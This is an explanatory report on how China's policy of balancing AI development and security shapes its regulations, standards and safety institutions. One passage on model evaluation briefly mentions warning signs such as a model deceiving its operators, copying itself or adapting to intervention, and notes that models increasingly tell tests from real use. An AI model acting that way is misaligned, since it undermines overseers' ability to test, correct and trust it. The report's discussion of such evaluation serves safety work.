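# China's policy of balancing AI development and safety, and how it shapes the country's institutions

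## How does China make AI policy, and what is an AI safety institute?

Chinese leaders and regulators say that policy on artificial intelligence (AI) must balance development and safety. They use two main phrases for this, 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinate development and security") and 发展和安全并重 ("equal weight on development and security"), which they apply to the whole economy as well as to AI. China is the main rival of the United States in building advanced AI, but no single Chinese body leads the work of studying the most capable models and testing them for serious risks, whereas Britain has had such a body since 2023.

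### Party and state

China has two parallel hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state, and the Party is senior. Its leaders are General Secretary Xi Jinping, the Politburo of about two dozen members, and the larger Central Committee, which meets in sessions called plenums. On the state side, the State Council acts as the cabinet and oversees the ministries. Real political power lies with the Party, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the system by Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Some bodies report directly to Party leaders, and Party committees steer state organisations from within.

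Party commissions sit above the ministries. A commission is a committee of senior leaders who oversee one field, and a permanent office handles its daily work. A government agency often serves as that office. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI services, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs that commission. In 2023 the Party also created a commission for science and technology, and the Ministry of Science and Technology became its office. South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party to take science and tech reins* linked the new commission to American efforts to contain Chinese technology.

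Commissions and top leaders give direction and approval but seldom work out the details of a rule. Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is a state planning agency, not a Party commission. The State Council issued the two large development plans, one in 2017 and the 2025 "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the rivalries among these bodies, and that any account of the system is partly informed speculation.

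### Which texts bind whom

A Chinese policy text can have political force, meaning officials must act on it, or legal force, meaning companies can face penalties for breaking it. The texts with the most political force have no direct legal force over companies.

The highest-ranking policy documents are those the Party leadership approves collectively. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, lists Party Congress reports, five-year plans and plenum communiqués among them. A Congress report takes about a year to draft and attracts several thousand suggested revisions, and its authority comes from the agreement reached through this process. Xi's speeches also rank high because Party rules now require officials to check new policy documents against them. For AI, the main example is the Third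 Plenum decision of July 2024, in which the leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The decision did not immediately require companies to change anything, but it gave ministries an instruction to carry out. State Council plans work in much the same way one level down. The State Council addressed its AI Plus plan to all provincial governments and ministries, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy*.

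Laws rank above regulations and below only the constitution, but a law can impose fewer duties on companies than a regulation does. The national legislature has passed no general law on AI, but it has added AI provisions to existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. The newsletter AI Safety in China judged that the new clause in the Cybersecurity Law works mainly as a policy signal and gives developers no new duties.

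Most of the binding detail is in department regulations, which the CAC and the ministries issue. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified three as the most concrete at the time: rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes (2022), and draft rules on generative AI (2023). Control of information was a central goal of all three. Regulators have since addressed other issues, for instance in the 2026 rules covered by AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

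Standards, which come next, are technical specifications. Many of the AI standards come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under CAC guidance. Standards also have ranks. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces one set of requirements from a technical document in February 2024, to a draft national standard that May, to a final national standard in April 2025. A standard can matter much more than its formal rank suggests because regulators rely on it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that before legally launching a model, a developer must file it with the CAC, and the model must pass the CAC's standards.

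Guidance documents are not binding, but they can quickly turn into standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) gives the example of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that TC260 published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. Within four months of publishing the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it. It was inviting organisations to help write a standard for grading risks ten days after the revision.

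Voluntary pledges have the least force, because a company that ignores one breaks no rule. In December 2024, 17 companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed AI safety commitments that included a system for testing models.

### Why officials repeat the same words

Party leaders announce their decisions in set phrases, called *tifa* (提法), which officials must repeat word for word. The Party treats each phrase as an exact statement of its leaders' judgement, so a change in wording means a change in judgement. In Wang's example, the Party's formula gave markets a "fundamental role" in allocating resources until the 2013 reform decision changed this to a "decisive role". The new wording signalled to officials that the leadership wanted to rule out excessive state interference.

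Lower officials respond to a new phrase by repeating it in their speeches and reports, a practice called *biaotai* (表态), roughly "declaring one's position". If many of them stay silent or prefer an older phrase, an observer may suspect a dispute at the top. But repeating a phrase is more reliable evidence of alignment than of action. One local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a work report which leaves out the tasks set from above "is not a good report", however much its writer has done. Even Party newspapers complain of "false loyalty". When a regulator opens an AI document with the words about balancing development and safety, it may be guided by them or may only be following convention.

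Changes of wording need similar care. China Media Project's *Talking at Cross Straits* (2024), on policy towards Taiwan, cautions against judging a policy by the wording of any one speech, and Wang objects to counting how often a word occurs in a single report. A new phrase is better evidence once it has appeared in a collectively approved document and other officials have started using it. In April 2025, the official summary of a Politburo study session said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". AI Safety in China identified this as the government's first use of the phrase about AI and took it to suggest greater concern, which is a reasonable reading, although the phrase alone is weak evidence for it.

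Wang adds that many set phrases address a conflict between two priorities with an instruction to the Party to pursue both. The phrase about development and safety is one of them.

### The two senses of *anquan*

The word for "safety" in the phrase, *anquan* (安全), also means "security". It covers protection from accidents as well as from enemies and disorder, and only the context shows which a writer means. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that some analysts write "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle, which calls for "equal emphasis on development and security".

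The second version of that framework gives a clear example of the accident sense. It warns that people could lose control of advanced AI and recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, so that humans keep the final decision.

An example of protection from political disorder is the Standardization Administration of China's draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its list of risks begins with content that violates "socialist core values", and the first item under that heading is incitement to subvert state power. This is content security, which means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of what AI systems produce. The standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET's translators changed it to "safety" because they judged that the standard deals mostly with unforeseen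 problems and less with deliberate sabotage, so competent readers can disagree about the word even when they have the full text.

China Media Project and Sheehan also disagree about Chinese policy as a whole. China Media Project argues that political control comes first whenever Chinese authorities speak of AI safety, and notes that 10 of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 pledge also contributed to the CAC's content-heavy standards. Sheehan sees a wider concern emerging. In the Third Plenum decision, the AI clause appears near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while generative AI content is covered in a separate section. He concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. The two readings rest on different texts, which makes them easier to reconcile. Concern about political content has driven the binding rules, while accidents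 and extreme risks have so far appeared mostly in high-level decisions and non-binding guidance.

### Frontier risks and how to test for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term gained official standing through the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed along with the United States, the European Union and others at a British summit in November 2023. The signatories were particularly concerned about misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person does using an AI system, for example by attacking a computer network or making a chemical weapon. Loss of control is the risk that a system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, placing misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions".

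A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. To evaluate for misuse, testers check whether the model gives a would-be attacker real help. To evaluate for loss of control, they look for warning signs, such as the model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without assistance, or adapt when people try to intervene. A reassuring result does not prove a model safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

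In China, "evaluation" often refers to content testing. The CAC's standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month, and political content comes first on the list of risks the questions must cover. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model can help build a weapon.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI for serious risks. Britain announced the first one at the time of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public, at home and abroad. Ministers argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, since the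 tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

The UK institute has since changed its name to the AI Security Institute, which its director links to a more focused remit (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). In Chinese, the old and new names could be identical. Its work still follows the original outline. It briefs officials, turns research findings into standards and protocols, and tests models with the companies that build them. Its international work includes a joint statement with Germany in June 2026 and a partnership with Australia's institute.

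Governments have built such institutes in two forms, one of which is the stand-alone agency. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the British, American and Japanese institutes in this group and finds that all three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Britain's was much larger than the American one, with around £100 million and dozens of researchers compared with $10 million and about a dozen staff.

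The other form is a network, in which existing institutions work under a shared mandate. Canada, France and India chose this form, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). China did too with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. Unlike an agency, which has its own staff and a head who answers for the results, a network is made up of members that keep their separate identities and still need someone to decide who tests what.

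This raises two questions. Does the phrase about balancing development and safety steer decisions on AI, or does it give officials an acceptable justification for decisions they make for other reasons? And why does no single body lead on frontier AI safety, when China's ruling party can create a commission, and assign an agency to work for it, whenever its leaders agree that a subject matters enough?

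## What does "balancing development and safety" mean in Chinese politics?

Party leaders paired development with security long before they had a policy on AI. In their older texts, *anquan* nearly always means protection from enemies, unrest or economic shocks, so "security" is usually a better translation than "safety".

### The pairing before Xi

Deng Xiaoping, who began China's economic reforms in 1978, left the Party two slogans with competing priorities: "development is the hard truth" (发展是硬道理) and "stability overrides everything". The 1997 Party Congress combined them in a formula for handling the relationship between reform, development and stability. Shangguan's *Historical Experience of the Communist Party of China in Coordinating Development* places this formula in the middle of a longer history. Mao's government came to expect war and planned the economy around it. From 1964, it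 built a second industrial base as a strategic rear. After 1978, growth became the goal and stability a condition for reaching it. Under Xi, in this account, the Party handles development and security as a single task.

The scheme is flattering to the present leader, but Shangguan acknowledges that the two goals are hard to reconcile. Development brings change and risk while security requires stability, so a government that wants both may neglect one for the other. Shangguan criticizes much Chinese research for assuming that the two are in harmony.

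According to Shangguan, the exact wording 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinate development and security") dates to a 2006 white paper on defence. Officials in charge of computer networks already had a similar phrase, which Zhejiang Online (2016) traces to a 2003 document on information security that told them to 以安全保发展，在发展中求安全 ("use security to protect development, and seek security within development"). A 2016 national strategy changed the second half to 以发展促安全 ("use development to promote security"). According to Zhejiang Online, the old wording meant that officials should not halt development to stay secure, and the new wording also made development a means of becoming secure. This allowed supporters of faster growth to defend it as a security measure.

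### From the 2014 speeches to the Data Security Law

Xi set out his version in two speeches in 2014, each at the first meeting of a new Party body. On 27 February he told officials at the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs to "balance security and development", in the words of the official English text, *Build China into a Cyberpower* (2021). The Chinese phrase, 处理好安全和发展的关系, literally means "handle well the relationship between security and development" and has no word for "balance".

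On 15 April Xi told the new Central National Security Commission that 发展是安全的基础，安全是发展的条件 ("development is the foundation of security, security is the condition of development"). The Chinese text is in Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a study guide for the university's Party committees that collects Xi's statements on security by date. The speech introduced the "holistic approach to national security", which treated eleven fields, from the military to ecology, as parts of one system. Xi also said that ensuring national security was 头等大事 ("a matter of the first importance") if the Party was to 巩固执政地位 ("consolidate its governing position"). The official English translation, in Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), uses "leadership role" instead of "governing position".

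That November, according to the Lanzhou collection, Xi told a foreign affairs conference to coordinate (统筹) "the two big matters" of development and security. By February 2017 he was using the phrase in its present form.

In April 2016, Xi devoted a section of a long speech on cybersecurity, *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, to the relationship between security and development. He said that 安全是发展的前提，发展是安全的保障 ("security is the precondition of development, development is the guarantee of security") and that the two must advance in step. He added that absolute security does not exist, and that a country which pursues it regardless of cost takes on a heavy burden and may neglect something else. He also wanted regulators to escape a familiar cycle, 一放就乱、一管就死 ("let go and there is chaos, take control and everything dies").

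The Cybersecurity Law followed in November 2016. Article 3 of the original text commits the state to 网络安全与信息化发展并重 ("equal weight on network security and the development of informatisation"). This pair is narrower than the one in Xi's phrase because it concerns the spread of digital technology rather than development in general. In September 2019, People's Daily reported that Xi had used the same verb to call for equal weight on 安全可控 ("security and controllability") and 开放创新 ("open innovation"). In the same instruction, he told officials to cultivate AI vigorously.

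Meanwhile, the "coordinate" version had entered the documents that bind officials most. In his report to the 2017 Party Congress, Xi called it 一个重大原则 ("a major principle") of how the Party governs. At the Fifth Plenum in October 2020, the Central Committee devoted a chapter to it in the proposals for the next five-year plan.

The Data Security Law of 2021 then put the phrase into statute. Under Article 13, the state 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinates development and security"), uses the data industry's growth to promote data security, and uses data security to protect that growth. The article places no specific obligations on companies, which come instead from other parts of the law, such as those on security reviews and export controls.

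### The 2025 white paper and its English version

In May 2025 the State Council Information Office published *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on national security (Cui, 2025, *Key role of national security stressed*, China Daily). It names twenty fields of security, including AI, which was not on Xi's 2014 list. One of its parts deals entirely with development and security. The government's Chinese and English versions of the paper differ in ways that affect how foreigners read the phrase.

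| Chinese wording | Literal translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 统筹发展和安全 | coordinate development and security | "an integrated approach to development and security" |
| 发展与安全并重 | equal weight on development and security | "ensuring both development and security" |
| 在发展中固安全，在安全中谋发展 | consolidate security within development, seek development within security | "Equal Emphasis on Development and Security" |
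| 处理好发展和安全的关系 | handle well the relationship between development and security | "properly balance development and security" |
| 发展是硬道理、安全也是硬道理 | development is the hard truth, and security is also the hard truth | "attaches paramount importance to both" |
| 不发展是最大的不安全 | not developing is the greatest insecurity | "stagnation leads to insecurity" |

The English translation adds "equal emphasis" where the Chinese does not mention equality, and omits it from the line about AI, where the Chinese uses 并重 ("equal weight"). The AI line nearly repeats a principle from the 2023 rules on generative AI, but people who read only the English would miss the connection. They would also miss that the "hard truth" line echoes Deng's slogan. Xi had used this line in February 2025, and it gives security the standing that Deng's slogan had reserved for development.

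### "Coordinate", "equal weight" and "balance"

Shangguan explains the verb *tongchou* (统筹) as unified planning and comprehensive consideration. A planner looks at both goals together and decides how they fit, and can favour one for years without breaching the instruction. The State Council Information Office uses the same verb for external and internal security, and for traditional and non-traditional threats, without suggesting that the two items in each pair deserve equal weight.

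*Bingzhong* (并重), roughly "both weighty", is a stronger commitment because it means that neither goal may count for less than the other. That is hard to enforce because faster growth and a lower chance of disaster can't be measured in a common unit. Nobody can therefore prove that an official has given one of them too little weight.

Unlike the English word "balance," neither Chinese verb implies that more of one thing means less of the other. A minister who coordinates development and security can claim to increase both at once, and the Party expects ministers to do so.

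The two verbs are also compatible. An official statement quoted by Shangguan uses both in an instruction to the Party to "persist in coordinating development and security, attach equal importance to both". A switch from one verb to the other in an AI document is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy. The order of the nouns is no better as evidence. Xi put security first when he spoke about cyberspace and development first when he spoke about national strategy, and CnAISDA's official English name puts safety first.

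### The official reading

The government says that development and security depend on each other. The State Council Information Office argues that unsolved development problems can turn into security risks, while poor security holds development back. Growth pays for defence, technology and public services, and order lets investors and households plan ahead. In this view, development and security are like the wings of a bird or the wheels of a cart, images that Xi applied to cybersecurity and information technology in 2014.

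Chinese scholars have extended the argument. Chen and Guo (2023), in *统筹发展和安全的政治经济学解析*, describe a "dynamic balance", in which the right mix changes with circumstances. They attribute China's ability to maintain this balance to the Party's leadership of the economy, which makes the Party the coordinator. Yao (2025), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, applies the official view to AI in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, under the motto "two hands, both strong". Yao wants developers to consider security from the first stages of design, regulators to adjust their oversight to how a system is used, and someone to monitor the system for emergencies once it is running. If this works, safety measures slow development only a little, because developers fix problems early.

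Much of this is sensible. A public disaster could set an industry back by years, and a poor country cannot afford good regulators. But officials conclude too much from the argument. If development and security each require the other, a government needs some minimum of both. It does not follow that more of one always brings more of the other. Even in a country above both minimums, a company that spends a month testing a model delays selling it by a month. Xi's warning against absolute security implies that such tradeoffs exist, since no amount of security would be too much if more of it always helped growth.

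### Critical readings

Some critics take the phrase as a polite way of putting the Party's survival first. Lau (2025), writing with the research firm China Policy, calls the pairing a "core mantra" of Xi's rule, in which whatever the state builds must also help keep the Party-state safe. The white paper strongly supports this reading. It puts political security first and defines it as, above all, protecting the Party's leadership and governing position. It also directs officials to plan security in every other field from this standpoint, and to stop non-political risks from growing into political ones. In December 2020 Xi gave the Politburo ten principles for national security work. Coordinating development and security was the fourth, and putting political security first was the fifth.

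These texts rank political security above other kinds of security, but they do not rank security as a whole above development. A chatbot that questions the Party's right to rule therefore threatens the highest-ranked interest, while the risk of a model escaping its operators' control has no fixed rank. In the February 2025 speech in the Lanzhou collection, Xi
put political security first, then in a separate sentence placed AI safety under public safety, much as the Third Plenum decision had done. A serious AI accident could become a political matter, and officials who expected one would have reason to treat it as such. Goto (2025), in *中国が「国家安全」をめぐる白書を発行*, a commentary from Japan's defence research institute, finds both confidence and anxiety in the white paper and points out how broadly China defines national security. Under such a broad definition, a risk can gain priority without any change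 to the phrase "balancing development and safety".

Others could read the same texts as putting growth first and treating security mostly as a reason to build more. The white paper says that "not developing is the greatest insecurity," with no matching statement that insecurity is the greatest failure of development. Shangguan goes further, writing that security "is not the highest goal" and that development is the greatest security. The white paper also makes the right to development a red line of national security, so foreign export controls count as a security threat and a strong domestic industry counts as protection.

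The white paper also contains the opposite claim, that high-quality development is impossible without high-level security, so the growth-first reading depends on which sentence one stresses. The two readings are compatible. The growth-first reading probably describes the Party's habits better when its rule is not in question, while the regime-security reading fits better when it is.

A more skeptical view is that the phrase is vague enough for any agency to cite. The white paper applies it to housing, local government debt, grain, foreign trade and new technology, so it cannot be very precise guidance on any of them. In practice, it does prevent officials from openly proposing to stop a technology until it is perfectly safe, or to ignore its dangers for the sake of growth. A passage that Shangguan quotes condemns both as mistakes. But few officials would want to defend either extreme, and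 nearly every dispute about AI falls between them.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose a Chinese company has finished a powerful new model. It refuses to answer most forbidden political questions, but persistent users can still get banned material out of it. A foreign rival is a few months ahead. An official at the CAC wants to delay the release, but an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for industrial policy, wants to allow it.

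The CAC official can quote Xi's line from the 2016 speech that security is the precondition of development. In the same speech, Xi said that the state must firmly stop anyone who uses the internet to promote the overthrow of state power. His July 2023 instruction on internet work, also in the Lanzhou collection, repeats the phrase about coordinating development and security and adds 管得住是硬道理 ("being able to keep control is the hard truth"). The official could also ask for a closer look at the company's systems. *General Secretary Xi Jinping's Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China*, a Cyberspace Administration of China text on Xi's internet policy, argues that cybersecurity requires more government visibility into private industry. The official can also argue that a short delay protects the industry's growth, because a scandal could bring a crackdown on every AI company.

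The MIIT official can also quote the 2016 speech. In it, Xi called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. He said problems would naturally appear when people used new Chinese products, and that developers could keep improving them in use. He also warned against pursuing absolute security regardless of cost. Delaying the model's release would leave Chinese firms relying on a foreign model or falling further behind it. Under the white paper's line about not developing, that would be a security failure, so releasing the model serves security as well as growth.

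Both officials quote Xi correctly, and neither has to argue against the phrase. They disagree about how likely a scandal is, how much harm a few months' delay would do, and whose mistake would be worse. An observer who knew only the phrase could not predict which of them would win. The roles could also reverse, with MIIT holding back a model that depends on foreign chips and the CAC welcoming one that spreads approved views abroad.

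### Ranking, threshold and responsibility

The phrase does not rank its two goals. The white paper gives both top priority, calling high-quality development 第一要务 ("the first task") and national security 头等大事 ("the matter of first importance"). When the two conflict, officials have to rely on a more specific rule or an order from above.

The white paper also gives no level of risk at which an AI developer must stop. It tells officials to define security boundaries and hold the bottom line, and its passage on AI mentions a system of regulation and assessment, but it sets a numerical limit for food and not for AI. Farmland must not fall below 1.8 billion mu, about 120 million hectares. Farmland is easier to measure than the danger of a model, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the farmland figure shows that the leadership can turn a general concern about security into a specific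 limit that local officials can be shown to have broken.

The phrase also leaves open who should coordinate development and safety. China has a Party commission for science and technology, which could claim responsibility for development, and another for national security, which could claim responsibility for safety. According to Lau, Fu Xiaoqiang, a vice-president of a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, has advised closer coordination between the two commissions. This advice would be unnecessary if the phrase settled who was in charge.

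Chinese leaders can resolve divided authority by putting one body in charge, as they did with internet policy. Before 2014, so many agencies shared in governing the internet that Chinese commentators spoke of 九龙治水 ("nine dragons managing the waters"). Huanqiu, a state-run news site, quoted Xi complaining that many bodies were in charge, their functions overlapped and efficiency was low. The leadership responded by creating the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs. At its first meeting, Xi told the group to provide centralised leadership and separately told officials to handle security and development well. For frontier AI safety, Chinese leaders have told officials to handle both goals well but have not told any one body to provide centralised leadership.

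## How has the balance shifted in China's AI policy?

Chinese officials have described development and safety in much the same words for a decade, but what they ask of AI companies has changed several times. The changes are easiest to see in details such as which companies a rule covers, what a developer must guarantee, and whether a goal has a numerical target and a deadline.

### Growth first, then controls

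The State Council's 2017 AI plan was mainly a plan for growth. It aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Planners also wanted the first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with an ability to assess and control AI's security risks. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo to study AI's potential risks and keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". Officials still use those words, and People's Daily cited the instruction in a June 2026 article on AI as a key variable in national security.

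The first binding rules dealt mostly with control. The CAC led work on the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on synthetic media, during a wider campaign to rein in internet companies. Zou (2026), a law professor in Beijing, argues in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* that the synthetic-media rules already established the principle of giving equal weight to development and security. This reading is generous, since the first article of those rules lists stronger management, socialist core values and national security among their aims but does not mention development.

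### The 2023 generative AI measures

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies rushed to build rivals. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for such services, which DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives in Chinese and English. In July the CAC and six other bodies issued the final text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or "interim measures", which differs from the draft in almost every article. It took effect on 15 August.

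| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | The CAC | The CAC and six others |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Providing services to the public, with an exemption for research and internal use |
| Guiding principle | Support for homegrown technology | "Equal weight on development and security", with "inclusive and prudent" regulation |
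| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, retrain the model, and report to the authorities |
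| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None, but regulators can suspend a service |

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, expected in their commentary *平衡与发展* that the change in scope would make compliance much easier while a model is still in development. The change also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI only among their own staff. The draft may have been narrower than its English version suggests, since the Chinese sentence can mean only research that leads to a public service, but the final text removed this ambiguity.

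The final text requires developers to make an effort to improve their training data, whereas the draft required them to guarantee that it was true. No company could ensure that, because a large model learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. A regulator could therefore have found almost any developer in breach of the draft rule. Under the final text, a developer can defend itself by showing what it did to improve the data.

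Dropping the draft's three-month deadline was a smaller concession than it seems. Providers must now act promptly against illegal content, which may mean much sooner than three months. They must also report it to the authorities, which the draft did not require.

Several other changes favoured control. The final text added national security to the measures' purposes, banned output that harms the national image, and gave the CAC explicit power to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. The drafters also eased some rules for companies. They removed a vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order" and a ban on profiling users from what they type, though removing the second ban weakened users' privacy protections.

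Duan, Cai and Jin concluded that the final text put more emphasis on innovation and did a better job of coordinating development and security. The evidence supports their first conclusion for technical duties, but not for political content. The CAC may well have changed the training-data duty because the draft was unworkable, without changing its priorities. But that does not explain why the final text has no fines of its own, or why it has a new chapter promoting shared computing power and public training data.

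One reason for the shift may be that the longer list of issuing bodies included the NDRC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which all have a mission to promote industry or research. The Ministry of Public Security, the broadcasting regulator and the Ministry of Education also signed the final text. The CAC approved the measures at its own meeting on 23 May, almost seven weeks before the joint issue date, and the published record does not show which body asked for which change. Duan, Cai and Jin attribute much of the shift to public comments.

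Older controls still restricted some AI products after the friendlier text appeared. On 31 July, a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023). The operator cited the 2022 synthetic-media rules and the need for licences, including one from MIIT, the ministry responsible for industry.

### From the Third Plenum to AI Plus

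The Central Committee's Third Plenum decision of July 2024 included a brief instruction to 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish an oversight system for AI safety"). The Committee named no ministry to carry it out, but set 2029 as the deadline for all the reforms in the decision. The decision also called for better policies to develop AI as a strategic industry.

Leaders' warnings became more vivid the following year. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that "reckless competition among countries" over AI could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark in a collection of statements that suggest China would cooperate. Its publisher, MIRI, is an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The quotations come from speeches to foreign audiences and are not a representative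 sample of Chinese policy.

The Politburo's study session on 25 April 2025, its first on AI since 2018, is better evidence because its main audience was Chinese officials. AI Safety in China reports that Xi asked for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and promised tax incentives, government procurement and help with financing. On safety, he wanted "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". This wording was much more specific than the Third Plenum's because it listed what the oversight system should be able to do.

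Xi seems to have had AI as a whole in mind at the session, so it is weak evidence of concern about frontier AI in particular. The official summary did not single out the most powerful models or mention generative AI. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public.

But the State Council repeated the three functions in its AI Plus plan that August, and Xi named them again in July 2026, so the new wording probably reflects settled policy.

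At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that how to balance development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025). Chinese officials usually present the two goals as supporting each other, but Li described the balance as unresolved. A month later, his cabinet published its largest plan for spreading AI.

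*PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists six areas covered by the AI Plus plan: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The plan's best-known targets are for the use of smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision). The government wants the rate of use to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets are imprecise because the rate could refer to people, companies or devices, but local officials can still report progress against them. The plan's safety passage calls for monitoring and emergency response but sets no comparable target, such as a share of powerful models that must pass an independent test.

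In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under MIIT that tests AI models, described AI Plus as a "development flywheel" in which innovation leads to more use and more use leads to further innovation. It argued that the industry could grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the flywheel. This reflects the official view that safety supports growth, but presents growth as the driving force.

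The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continued to promote both AI development and safety. In its proposals for the plan in October 2025, the Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus and told officials to take the lead in AI applications. It also asked for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, the same four items that Xi had listed in April. A separate chapter on national security included AI among the emerging fields in which the state should strengthen its capabilities. The CAC, the main regulator of AI content, also publicly supported the plan's growth aims. Shortly after the proposals, its chief engineer, Wu Dong, said that China would keep prioritising AI development during the plan period (Li 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

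### Stronger warnings in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhang Linghan explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that the new Article 3 places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and the "holistic approach to national security". Article 20, the AI clause, supports research, training data and computing power, and calls for risk monitoring and safety oversight. It gives developers no new duties, but the amendments raised penalties elsewhere in the law. According to Zou, network operators can be fined up to 10 million yuan if they fail in their security duties with especially serious consequences, and the individuals directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan.

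On 7 September the Supreme People's Court also adopted the principle of equal weight, in an opinion on AI disputes that copies the main principle of the 2023 measures almost word for word. The opinion generally makes a company liable for harm only if the company was at fault, which is gentler on developers than automatic liability. But if a chatbot damages someone's reputation and its provider fails to act promptly after a complaint, the provider is liable. Zou concludes that coordinating development and security requires continuous adjustment, and that stricter rules do not always make people safer.

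In July, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time. According to the text in People's Daily, he began his proposals with openness and innovation and called AI a new engine of economic growth. He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and asked for laws and monitoring to keep AI "always under human control", in the English version that MIRI quotes. A Chinese ambassador had used similar language at the United Nations in 2023, but the words carry much more weight with Chinese officials when they come from Xi. The speech was about global governance, though, and placed no new duty on any Chinese company.

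On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published the security services' longest public warning about AI, an essay in the CAC's magazine. He had given AI one paragraph in an April 2025 essay on national security. The new essay set out six categories of risk, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists in Chinese.

| Risk | Chen's main concern |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
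| Cyberattacks | New models find software weaknesses quickly and make attacks cheaper |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products |
| Unequal development | Foreign governments restrict technology and divide the global supply chain |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, bias and unclear responsibility outrun existing law |
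| Warfare | Better algorithms decide who can see, judge and strike more accurately |

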